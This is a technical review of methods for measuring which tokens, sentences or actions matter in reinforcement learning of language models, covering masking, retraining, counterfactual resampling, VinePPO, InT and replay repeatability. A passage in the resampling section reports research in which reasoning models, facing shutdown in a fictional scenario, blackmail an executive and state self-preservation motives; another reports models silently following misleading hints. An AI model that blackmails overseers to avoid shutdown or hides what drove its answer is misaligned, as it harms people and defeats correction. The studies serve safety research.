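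Jiang and colleagues' training runs are more useful for deciding which tokens to weight. They compared ordinary distillation with a version that ignored rock tokens and their surroundings, and with one that ignored random stretches of text matched for length and token frequency. Ignoring rock tokens lowered accuracy slightly, while ignoring the random stretches lowered it much more. High loss was therefore a poor guide to how much a token contributed to learning. However, the median gradient of individual rock tokens was about 0.016, against 0.54 for rare high-loss tokens, so ignoring rock tokens may have lowered accuracy less simply because it removed less of the update.

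### The trouble with unfamiliar text

Overwriting finished text produces something the policy would never write, whereas forbidding a token still lets the policy generate its own continuation. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that their models had never seen padding in the middle of a text during pretraining. The fall in the answer's probability may therefore partly reflect the model's reaction to unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the masked text. That would help explain why masking "Break down the problem step by step" had such a large effect in the mango example. Khandoga and colleagues mention resampling from the policy as a cleaner alternative.

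Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make the objection precise. Suppose developers train a classifier to judge the sentiment of single words, then measure each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every score depends on how the classifier responds to the mask. Because the mask never appeared in the sentiment training, that response depends mostly on the model's starting parameters and the random seed. The scores accurately describe the classifier's behavior, but they don't show what it learned from the data.

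Hase and colleagues also measured how much the method of removing words affects a model's accuracy. They removed the same randomly chosen words from test sentences in five ways and tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained as classifiers, on each version. Replacing words with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.5 points lower than replacing them with the mask token. Deleting words gave accuracy up to 4.7 points lower than keeping them but blocking attention to them. Because they removed the same words each time, the choice of words can't explain differences this large.

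The mask token probably did well because it appears constantly in the pretraining inputs of BERT and RoBERTa. Left-to-right language models usually have no equivalent token. For them, blocking attention, as in the FlowTracer experiment, is likely to be a milder intervention than inserting padding, although it can still create contexts that never occurred in training.

Hase and colleagues make masked text familiar to the classifiers by adding a masked copy of every example during training. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the classifiers up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked text. It also changed the importance measurements. On one dataset, removing the supposedly important words reduced the classifier's confidence by 24 points less than before. Applying the same remedy in reinforcement learning would mean training the policy on partly masked reasoning,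 which could change the behaviour that the scores are meant to describe.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image classifiers. ROAR removes the pixels that a score ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new classifier from scratch, and measures its accuracy. Retraining takes more computation, but because the new classifier has learned from images with the same kind of gaps, a fall in accuracy is much more likely to reflect missing information than it would be without retraining.

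When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with a constant colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A classifier retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so only about a sixth of the original fall remained.

Removing features without retraining the model can give a good score to a completely wrong importance ranking. Hooker and colleagues showed this with artificial data that had 16 features, only four of which carried the signal, and noise shared by all 16. A model can use the other 12 features to estimate the noise and subtract it. Removing those 12 first disrupts this subtraction, so accuracy falls quickly and the uninformative features look important. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone, because the model could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

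Under ROAR, three popular gradient-based scores did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and mostly did worse, although all three had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates clearly beat the random ranking, so the test can distinguish better scores from poor ones.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues needed 2,700 training runs to evaluate 18 scores, five on each of 540 modified datasets. Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, because accuracy may not fall until every copy of some information has been removed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) adds that conclusions about the retrained classifier may not apply to the original.

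*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by deleting reasoning tokens step by step, choosing the deletions that best preserve the likelihood of the model's output. It then trains student models on the remaining text. These students did better than students trained on reasoning that several other methods had shortened to the same length. The deletions mostly removed linguistic scaffolding before symbolic calculations, but the ranking of the remaining tokens kept changing as the text got shorter.

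That experiment is good evidence that the surviving tokens are useful for training a student model. It is weaker evidence for a score that weights a policy's updates, because a student can learn to use information that the original policy ignored. A developer weighting updates needs to know how the current policy's choices affect its reward, and testing a newly trained model can't show that.

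## Resampling what the policy might have written instead

In counterfactual resampling, the policy writes both the replacement sentence and everything after it, which avoids the unfamiliar text and fixed continuation that masking involves. A researcher cuts a response just before one sentence and has the policy continue from there, typically 50 or 100 times, so that each continuation starts with a new sentence in place of the original. The researcher then cuts just after the original sentence, samples the same number of continuations, and compares the final answers in the two sets. All the runs share the same opening and the policy samples its words at random, so any difference beyond sampling noise must come from the sentence.

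A correlation between a sentence and the outcome is much weaker evidence. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model read résumés and decided whether to interview the candidates. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. A blander sentence, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points on one résumé. Macar and colleagues suggest that this sentence reminded the model that it was not yet deciding whether to hire anyone.

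### From forced answers to full continuations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of a sentence's importance. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, and ten problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one wrong response. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

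The oldest measure is forced-answer importance. After each sentence, the researchers stop the model and append words that introduce a final answer, repeating this 100 times. The score is the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after the sentence. Calculations score highest, but a sentence that starts a useful calculation may score zero because the model hasn't done the calculation yet.

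In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20 from five digits of four bits each, overlooking that the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its 13th sentence starts a conversion to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer of 19. Forced answers do not reveal this sentence's importance, but when Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue normally from each point, accuracy fell gradually over sentences 6 to 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13.

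Resampling importance is the KL divergence between the answers from these full continuations, with and without the original sentence. Counterfactual importance adds a condition on the replacement:

importance(S) = KL( p(answer | S replaced by T, where T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

The condition matters because the policy often writes the same thing again in other words. Suppose that after "Let me convert this to decimal" the policy answers correctly 60% of the time. If the researcher cuts the text before that sentence and lets the policy continue, it proposes the conversion again in 80% of runs. In the other 20% it does something else and is right only 10% of the time. Overall accuracy after the cut is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, so the sentence seems to raise accuracy by 10 percentage points. Compared only with the runs that do something else, it raises accuracy by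 50 points. If there is only one possible wrong answer, restricting the comparison this way increases the KL divergence between the answer distributions from 0.02 to 0.55.

Bogdan and colleagues judge whether a resampled sentence differs in meaning from the original by converting both into vectors with a small language model and measuring their cosine similarity. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. Two equations with different results may also get similar vectors, even though the difference could change the answer. The estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements qualify as different, which is especially likely for calculations because the preceding text largely determines them.

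Neither KL score would make a good training weight without further changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) points out that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards the right answer or away from it. It also counts movement between wrong answers. If a sentence leaves accuracy at 50% but changes the split between two wrong answers from 25–25 to 45–5, the score is 0.26, although the expected reward is the same. The condition on meaning also makes the reference depend on the action taken, a problem Meng and colleagues warned about. In the example, this multiplied the sentence's effect by five.

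### Planning, doubt and calculation

Bogdan and colleagues used a language model to sort the sentences into eight types. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had higher counterfactual importance on average than calculations and recalled facts. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern on the same ten problems. It is from a different family than the first, but DeepSeek trained both on outputs from its R1 model, so they may reason in similar ways.

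Du and colleagues ran a larger study with a simpler measure. They took 180 maths problems, generated ten responses to each, and sampled 50 continuations at every step. They scored each step by its advantage, which is how much it raised the chance of reaching the response's own final answer. Testing hundreds of steps separately would produce many false alarms, so they modelled the chance as constant over stretches of steps, with jumps between them. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

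In Qwen3-1.7B without its extended thinking mode, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and the share was even lower with thinking on. In correct responses without thinking, expressions of doubt and self-checks were most often consequential. With thinking on, calculations and expressions of doubt were. Bogdan and colleagues had found low importance for both calculations and self-checks, so only doubt ranks high in all of these results. The studies differ in models, measures and the length of a step, and any of these could explain the disagreement. A rule that gives planning sentences extra weight everywhere would be premature.

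Even sentences of the same type can have very different effects. In one geometry solution, the model began two sentences by suspecting an error. The first didn't change the chance of the final answer, but the second, in which the model found a wrong sign in a point's coordinates, raised it from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues also found fewer consequential steps on easier benchmarks, where the model often reaches its answer from any starting point. Bogdan and colleagues chose their ten problems because the model sometimes failed them, which made its solutions unusually likely to contain important sentences.

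### Ideas that come back

Resampling can underestimate a sentence's importance when the policy tends to return to the same plan. If a resampled continuation leaves out the plan at first but proposes it again five sentences later, the final outcome barely changes. The measured effect is then close to zero even though the policy depends on the plan.

Macar and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Bogdan's, studied this in a fictional scenario where a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. They took 20 responses that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

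They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of resampling that its content survives. After the first cut, they search the new text for the sentence most similar to the original. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they cut again before that sentence and resample, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears or they reach a limit. Their stricter importance measure, counterfactual++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

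importance++(S) = KL( p(outcome | no sentence after the cut resembles S) ‖ p(outcome | S kept) )

All types of sentence had fairly similar importance under the ordinary counterfactual measure, but sentences that formed a plan stood out under the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored about 0.001 to 0.003 and disappeared after one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any type in all four models. Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements are mostly rationalisations and don't drive the blackmail.

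The high score for plans is less convincing, because the stricter measure selects runs by what happened after the cut. A model that blackmails someone will usually state a plan to do so first, so keeping only the runs without such a plan removes most of the blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any influence. This selection would tend to raise scores, so it doesn't easily explain the low scores for self-preservation. The experiment shows that stating the motive had little effect, but the threat of shutdown remains in the prompt in every run, so the model may still have acted on the motive without stating it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and not definitive evidence.

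Another experiment tested whether it matters that the policy itself writes the replacement sentences. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Handwritten sentences and ones borrowed from other responses changed the rate of blackmail little. Sentences that the policy produced at that point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Part of the difference may come from context, since a policy is more likely to express doubt where the preceding text gives it a reason to. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored handwritten insertions more often than resampled ones (24.5% against 11.4%), but on maths problems they ignored them less often (9.2% against 32.3%).

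### Sampled values inside the training loop

Resampling had already entered training in 2024. PPO, the standard method at the time, trains a second model called a value network to predict the chance of success from each point in a response. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, replaced its predictions with samples. Before each reasoning step, the policy writes K continuations, nine by default, and the average reward is the value at that point:

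V(before step t) = (1/K) · Σ reward of continuation k

advantage(step t) = V(after step t) − V(before step t)

If three of nine continuations sampled from just before a step succeed, and six of nine sampled from just after it succeed, every token in the step gets an advantage of +0.33. This number replaces the outcome's advantage instead of multiplying it, so the update can make some steps in a correct response less likely. The policy doesn't train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values. Nine continuations give a rough estimate for any one step, but the errors average out over many steps, and the expected update is right even with one continuation per estimate.

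Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the estimates from PPO's value network and the sampled values against averages of 256 continuations. Given five possible next steps, the value network picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training, while the sampled values identified it with high accuracy. Most steps had an advantage close to zero, as Du and colleagues later found.

In training on MATH and the easier GSM8K, VinePPO ended with higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO for models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The VinePPO and PPO runs differed only in how they estimated values, and both used settings tuned for PPO, so the comparison between them is clean. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, and it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the total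 time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

Those figures don't apply to current reasoning models. According to Zhang, a response to a GSM8K-level problem is about 500 tokens long, and one to a hard competition problem is 10,000 to 30,000 or more. A response 20 times as long has roughly 20 times as many steps, and the continuations from each step are also about 20 times as long, so the sampling takes about 400 times as many tokens. For analysis alone, sampling 100 continuations at each of the 144 sentences in one of Bogdan and colleagues' responses takes about 30 million tokens.

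Later methods reduce the compute needed by branching at fewer points and training on the branches as well. A branch that starts at a random point takes about half as much compute as a full response. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to set a compute budget, in which M responses with N branches each take about as much compute as M(1 + N/2) separate responses. With the compute for eight separate responses, a developer can generate two responses with six branches each, which gives 14 finished outcomes.

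TreeRL and TreePO, which Yang and colleagues describe in their survey, branch at tokens where the policy is uncertain. TreePO also reuses cached computations for the shared text, which reduces the compute needed for generation by up to 43%. Both methods use entropy only to choose where to branch and assign credit based on the outcomes of the branches, so an uncertain choice between two equally good phrasings receives little credit. But they may never branch at a mistake that the policy makes confidently.

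### Corrections the policy would rarely find

On very hard problems, resampling gives little to compare because nearly every continuation fails. In *InT*, short for intervention training, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026; a different group from the survey's) instead give the model its own failed solution and a correct reference solution. The model checks each step, finds the first mistake and writes a single replacement step. The researchers discard replacements that contain the final answer.

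They tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 334 olympiad-level problems that it had failed in all of 128 earlier attempts.

| Text the model continued from | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Solution up to and including the mistake | 0.071% | 29 |
| Solution up to just before the mistake | 0.073% | 31 |
| Same, plus a correction written without the reference solution | 0.171% | 47 |
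| Same, plus a correction written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |

Yang and colleagues report 32 continuations per problem, but the two columns are compatible only if there were more than 120. With 128, the first two rows would differ by about one correct answer in nearly 43,000 continuations. The mistake therefore had no detectable effect by the ordinary resampling measure, because the policy's other likely steps were just as unlikely to succeed. Continuing from the mistake was 22 times less likely to succeed than continuing from the correction. Both results are correct for the action they compare the mistake with, but a developer who weights updates by resampled effects would learn nothing from the first.

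The gain doesn't isolate the harm done by the mistake, because a correction can also bring in an idea from the reference solution. The result was weaker without that solution, which suggests that this happened.

For training, Yang and colleagues kept only corrections that led to at least one correct answer in 32 continuations, which left 1,076 problems out of about 4,500. They fine-tuned the model on each solution up to the mistake, followed by the correction, and then ran 400 steps of ordinary GRPO. Including the rest of the successful continuation in the fine-tuning data reduced the number of problems that the fine-tuned model could solve in one test from 202 to 111 out of 235, possibly because it narrowed the range of solutions the model would try.

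| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| GRPO | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| Fine-tuning on complete rewritten solutions, then GRPO | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| InT, then GRPO | 25.6 | 34.9 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise a gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, but GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of them. Their average also includes the training problems, which increases InT's lead over GRPO from 3.0 points to 5.5. The remaining improvement is useful evidence for short corrections, because two other ways of using the reference solutions did worse than GRPO alone. It isn't yet evidence that finding the first mistake was essential. Training on corrections at randomly chosen steps would test that.

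### Steps that matter and still score near zero

A necessary step can have no measured effect if the policy would reliably produce it anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any starting point. The step that evaluates one part of the expression has zero advantage, although a wrong value there could make the final answer wrong. They don't consider this a flaw, since we learn nothing new from the step about whether the policy will succeed.

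An influence can also be spread across many sentences, each with only a small effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and chose 40 responses that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied longer and longer openings of each response into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the response, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. A threshold like the 10 points that Du and colleagues use could miss every sentence in such a response.

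Redundancy can hide larger effects, and it also makes masking results misleading. Suppose a solution contains an error that the policy later has two chances to catch, first by checking the units and then by substituting the answer back into the problem. The policy makes each check with probability 0.9, independently of the other, and either check is enough to correct the error. The response under study includes both checks, so its answer is right.

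| Change to the response | Chance of a correct answer | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Resample from just before the units check | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Replace the units check with something else, then continue | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Keep the units check and replace the substitution | 1.00 | 0 |
| Replace both checks | 0 | 1.00 |

Together the two checks determine the answer, but each gets little or no credit when scored alone. The substitution scores zero only because it comes second. In a response without the units check, it would score 1.00 against a replacement. Requiring the replacement to differ in meaning helps a little with the first check and not at all with the second. The counterfactual++ measure doesn't solve the problem either, because it detects sentences that resemble the missing one, and a units check doesn't resemble a substitution. Shapley values would give each check 0.5, but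 computing them requires runs with both checks removed.

Real responses seem to contain a lot of redundancy. When Nikankin and colleagues intervened on single steps, for instance by deleting them, the model could still recover the correct answer from the remaining steps. They reported these experiments as negative results and used them as a reason to test whole sets of steps instead.

The low scores are accurate for an update that uses the resampled advantage directly, as VinePPO's does, because making the units check slightly more likely would hardly raise the success rate while the substitution is there as a backup. The scores also rise again if the policy starts making the checks less often. If the probability of each check fell to 0.5, the chance of success before the units check would be 0.75, and making the check would have an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.01. If a developer measured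 the weights at the start of training and then left them fixed, they would stay low for both checks even after the policy had begun to skip them.

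## How repeatable replayed outcomes are

Resampling estimates a step's effect from a limited number of continuations, so two careful measurements of the same step can differ. The same is true of executed replay, in which a researcher restores an agent's earlier state, carries out a chosen action and lets the run finish. Before using these measurements to judge scores that take little compute, researchers need to know how much the measurements vary between attempts.

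### Sampling error with a few continuations

Suppose a researcher samples n continuations after the original action and n after an alternative, and the true chances of success are p₁ and p₂. The standard error of the measured difference is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

When both chances are near one half, this is about √(0.5/n).

| Continuations per arm | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
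| 4 | 0.35 | ±0.69 |
| 9 | 0.24 | ±0.46 |
| 16 | 0.18 | ±0.35 |
| 50 | 0.10 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | 0.07 | ±0.14 |
| 192 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |

With 16 continuations per arm, a measured effect of +0.20 is compatible with any true effect from about −0.15 to +0.55. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 takes 0.5 × (1.96/0.10)² ≈ 192 continuations per arm, and halving that interval takes four times as many. The error is smaller when success is rare. If the chance of success is 5% in both arms, the standard error with 16 continuations per arm is 0.08, but an action can lower a 5% chance by at most 0.05.

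Errors of this size mostly cancel in an average over many steps, but they matter a great deal for a list of the most important steps. If a researcher measures 100 positions with 16 continuations per arm and none of the positions has any effect, the largest measured effect will typically be about +0.44.

### Feeding the text back in

Rounding also makes replayed outcomes vary. While a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far. Most replay studies don't keep these results but feed the text back in and let the model recompute them, on the assumption that this restores the original state. But computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. That order depends on how many requests the computer processes together, and on whether the model reads a passage all at once or writes it token by token. When two tokens are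 almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and therefore the text that follows.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this affects estimates of a token's importance. Matteson sampled eight answers to each of a set of GSM8K problems and picked tokens where the policy's most likely choice was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the second. At each one, he compared the success rate after the original token with the success rate after the best alternative, usually with four continuations of each.

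Matteson did this in three passes with the same random seeds. The cached pass resumed from the stored results of the original generation. The repeat pass sent the same requests again. The re-fed pass cleared the stored results and fed the text in again. He then counted how often an estimate's sign (positive, zero or negative) differed from its sign in the cached pass. He calls the disagreement between the cached pass and its repeat the replica floor, since no replay method can be expected to do better.

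| Setting | Repeat pass disagrees | Re-fed pass disagrees | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 continuations | 15.1% | 33.8% | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8 continuations | 10.4% | 35.7% | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 16 continuations | 23.0% | 36.8% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, always writing the likeliest token | 13.8% | 40.2% | 26.5 |
| A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO | 9.1% | 35.4% | 26.3 |
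| Phi-4-mini | 20.8% | 48.6% | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with batch-invariant kernels | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Re-feeding the text therefore changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the measurement, which itself changed the sign of 9% to 23% of the estimates. These percentages exclude tokens for which every pass gave zero, but include those for which only the re-fed pass gave a nonzero estimate. When Matteson counted only tokens with a nonzero estimate in the cached pass, the difference fell to between 7 and 21 points.

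Most of the changes were small. With four continuations per arm, one different answer moves the estimate by 0.25, enough to make a zero positive or negative. The estimate switched between positive and negative in at most 6.2% of cases after re-feeding and 5.9% in the repeat pass. The average estimate moved by −0.011 (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006). Matteson concludes that averages over many tokens are largely safe.

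The list of selected tokens changes when the measurement is repeated. Some training methods keep only the tokens with large measured effects, and Matteson imitated them by selecting tokens with an effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. He measured the overlap between two selections as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either. In the main setting, the overlap with the cached pass was 0.68 after re-feeding and 0.84 in the repeat pass. For Phi-4-mini, the figures were 0.34 and 0.63. With 16 continuations, they rose to 0.90 and 0.96, because fewer tokens were so close to the threshold that one different answer could move them across it.

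The last row of the table gives results with batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic and add numbers in the same order however many requests the computer is handling. All three passes gave identical estimates at all 395 tokens tested, so rounding explains the whole effect, at least in that setting.

The passes share seeds, so they would agree exactly if the arithmetic were also the same. The replica floor therefore measures rounding and leaves out the sampling error that comes from changing the seeds. Re-feeding probably adds little error to a study that draws fresh samples anyway. A rounding difference sends some continuations down another path, but the new path is about as representative of the policy as the old one, which would explain why the average barely moved. Batch-invariant kernels make an estimate repeatable but no more accurate, since four continuations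 per arm still give a standard error of up to 0.35.

Matteson didn't run a second re-fed pass, which would have tested this reading. If the two re-fed passes disagreed with each other as often as with the cached one, that would mean re-feeding only scatters the estimates, while close agreement would mean it shifts individual estimates consistently. The study covers only near-tied tokens, on one type of problem and one inference engine, so its percentages don't apply to all tokens. Matteson develops a tool for saving a model's stored state, which could be a conflict of interest, but recommends other people's batch-invariant kernels first.

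### C3 and the claim of exact restoration

Matteson mainly challenges the premise of C3, a method for training teams of language models. *Exact Is Easier* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when agents communicate only through text, the text is the complete state, so a researcher can restore any decision point exactly. In the paper's simplest team, a Reasoner analyses a maths problem and an Actor reads the analysis and writes the answer.

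The usual way to measure an agent's contribution is to remove it and see what happens. Chen and colleagues object that this changes what the other agents read. Suppose the Reasoner's analysis is sound but the Actor makes a mistake, and the Actor would also fail alone. Removing the Reasoner leaves the reward at zero, so its good analysis gets no credit. C3 instead keeps the earlier text fixed, samples several alternative messages from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish after each. Its credit for message j is:

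credit(j) = average reward after message j − average reward after the other messages

If four messages lead to rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, the credits are −0.67, +0.67, +0.67 and −0.67. Each message is left out of its own baseline, so a lucky result can't raise the baseline it is compared with. C3 carries out the alternative run, although Chenchen Zhang's survey describes it as using a language model to approximate that run.

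The estimates are "exact" in the sense that their average is correct, though individual estimates can be noisy. Rounding that doesn't change the average is consistent with this, so the dispute with Matteson is smaller than it seems. The current version of the paper cites Matteson's result and tests repeatability on rewards, not token probabilities. But the claim fails when an agent depends on something outside the text. Chen and colleagues say a trace must also contain any persistent memory, the decisions about which agent acts next, and the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call.

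To measure repeatability, they took four continuations of each alternative message, split them into two halves, and correlated the halves. The correlation should be about:

S / (S + 2N)

S is the variance of the messages' true values at a decision point, and N is the variance that sampling adds to an average of four continuations. In the two-agent team, S was 0.077 and N was 0.023, which predicts a correlation of 0.63. The observed correlation was 0.64. In a chain of ten agents, S was 0.003 and N was 0.049, which predicts a correlation of 0.03. The observed correlation was 0.01. The observed correlations for chains of three and five agents were 0.16 and 0.15.

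The main reason for the fall is that the alternatives in longer chains barely differ in value, which perfect restoration wouldn't change. By the same formula, two independent measurements in the ten-agent chain would need roughly 65 continuations per message to reach a correlation of 0.5, compared with one or two in the two-agent team.

Chen and colleagues also compared C3 with a reference built from 16 continuations per message that C3 hadn't used, again in the two-agent team. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference. The ranking from a second batch of 16 had a correlation of only 0.73, which suggests that some of C3's shortfall comes from noise in the reference. A model trained on C3's own data to predict each message's value reached 0.29, and it stayed below C3 even with four times as much training data.

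Each method used eight rollouts per problem during training. C3 used two Reasoner messages with four Actor messages after each, so it generated 10 messages instead of the 16 that eight separate runs would generate. The comparison methods were MAPPO, which uses a trained value model, and MAGRPO, which gives every agent the reward of the whole run. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B over five seeds.

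| Method | MATH500 | CMATH | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 | 85.8 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 88.0 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 |

Nearly all of C3's lead over MAGRPO comes from MATH500, where the limit of 512 tokens per message may favour a policy that has learned to write short messages. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a different set of benchmarks, C3 beat the starting model by 2.3 points and MAPPO beat it by 1.2, with one training run each. The best evidence that the replays themselves help is an ablation in an earlier version of the paper, in which C3's average fell from 90.9 to 86.4 when it stopped comparing messages that followed the same text.

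### Two banks of household tasks

A high correlation can also hide an unreliable ranking. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, who is not the author of the survey, tested this in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For 43 finished runs, Haiyue Zhang chose four turns each and measured an effect at every turn:

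effect = success rate after the original action − average success rate after four alternatives

Each of the five actions got 16 continuations in bank A and another 16 in bank B, with different random seeds. That makes 43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations over 172 turns, which took about 28 hours on one A100 GPU. The next table compares estimates from part or all of bank A with the full bank B.

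| Continuations per action in bank A | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the effects, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. Suppose one of ten turns has a large effect and the other nine have almost none. The large effect will show up in both banks, which is enough for a high Pearson correlation, but the order of the other nine will depend on noise. More continuations made the sizes much more repeatable but the order only slightly more so.

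The order was more stable within a single run, which is where a training method would use it. Of the 258 pairs of turns from the same run, 108 were tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.600, but the correlation was undefined for 14 of the 43 runs because all their effects were equal in one of the banks. Only 3 of the 172 individual effects in bank B were clearly different from zero, although Haiyue Zhang used a conservative method to compute the intervals.

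### A better action or a better position

Haiyue Zhang then tested whether scores that take little compute can find the turn where a different action could still rescue a failed run. For each of the 30 failed runs out of 43, Zhang used a score to choose one of the four turns, then used the success counts in bank A to choose one of the four alternative actions at that turn. The success rate for that action came from bank B.

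The three scores were the policy's confidence in its action, an "implicit credit" adapted from the HCAPO method, and a judgment from a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Implicit credit depends on the probability the policy assigns to the original action once the prompt includes the outcome. For each type of score, the lowest value marked the turn to change.

| Position chosen by | Success with the new action | Success when repeating the original action |
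|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Lowest implicit credit | 10.2% | 1.7% |
| Lowest judge score | 10.4% | 5.4% |

For both confidence and implicit credit, the new action raised success by 8.54 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 20.6. The two results aren't independent, since the scores picked the same turn in 23 of the 30 runs. The increase is good evidence that a different action can rescue some failed runs, but little evidence about the scores, because the same procedure also rescued some runs at random turns. The advantage over random turns was 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so it could easily be zero.

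The 8.54 points have three sources. Changing the action at an average turn gained 3.75 points. Another 2.45 points arose because repeating the original action, the baseline for comparison, happened to work less often at the chosen turns than elsewhere. Only the remaining 2.34 points came from the new actions succeeding more often at the chosen turns than at an average one.

The second bank was essential here. If all four alternatives at a turn succeed 10% of the time and each is continued 16 times, the highest of the four observed success rates will be about 18% on average. A researcher who picked the best alternative and reported its success rate from the same continuations would therefore find a false gain of about eight points, almost as large as the gain in this study.

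A follow-up on the same failures used the scores to choose among all 1,324 eligible turns, with new sets of continuations for picking the action and for evaluating it. Choosing an action by its success count had beaten taking the first alternative on the list by 7.5 points in the original data, but the advantage was only 0.8 points in the follow-up, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.8. Because the available turns and both sets of continuations had changed, it isn't clear which change reduced the advantage, but the smaller result is a reason not to rely on the first one.

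### What the revision changed

The first version of this audit appeared on 20 August 2026 with a much stronger conclusion. According to its abstract, none of the three signals (judge scores, implicit credit and confidence) was better than chance at identifying the steps that causally mattered, and 30.5% of the decision points had a measurable effect. The current version supports neither claim as written.

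One problem with the original audit was its reference, which used only three continuations per action. When Haiyue Zhang compared those estimates with bank B at the same 172 turns, the Spearman correlation was 0.063. Even a perfect importance score would have looked poor against a reference that ordered the turns almost at random.

Most of the nonzero effects, which appeared in 30.5% of turns, resulted from how the effect is calculated. With three continuations for each of five actions, the measured effect is zero only if the original action's success count equals the average count for all five. If just one of the 15 continuations succeeds, the estimate is either 1/3 or −1/12, even if all five actions are equally good. Of the 540 turns with a nonzero effect, 509 could not have had an effect of zero given their total number of successes. Only 24 of the 1,768 turns had a 95% interval that excluded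 zero.

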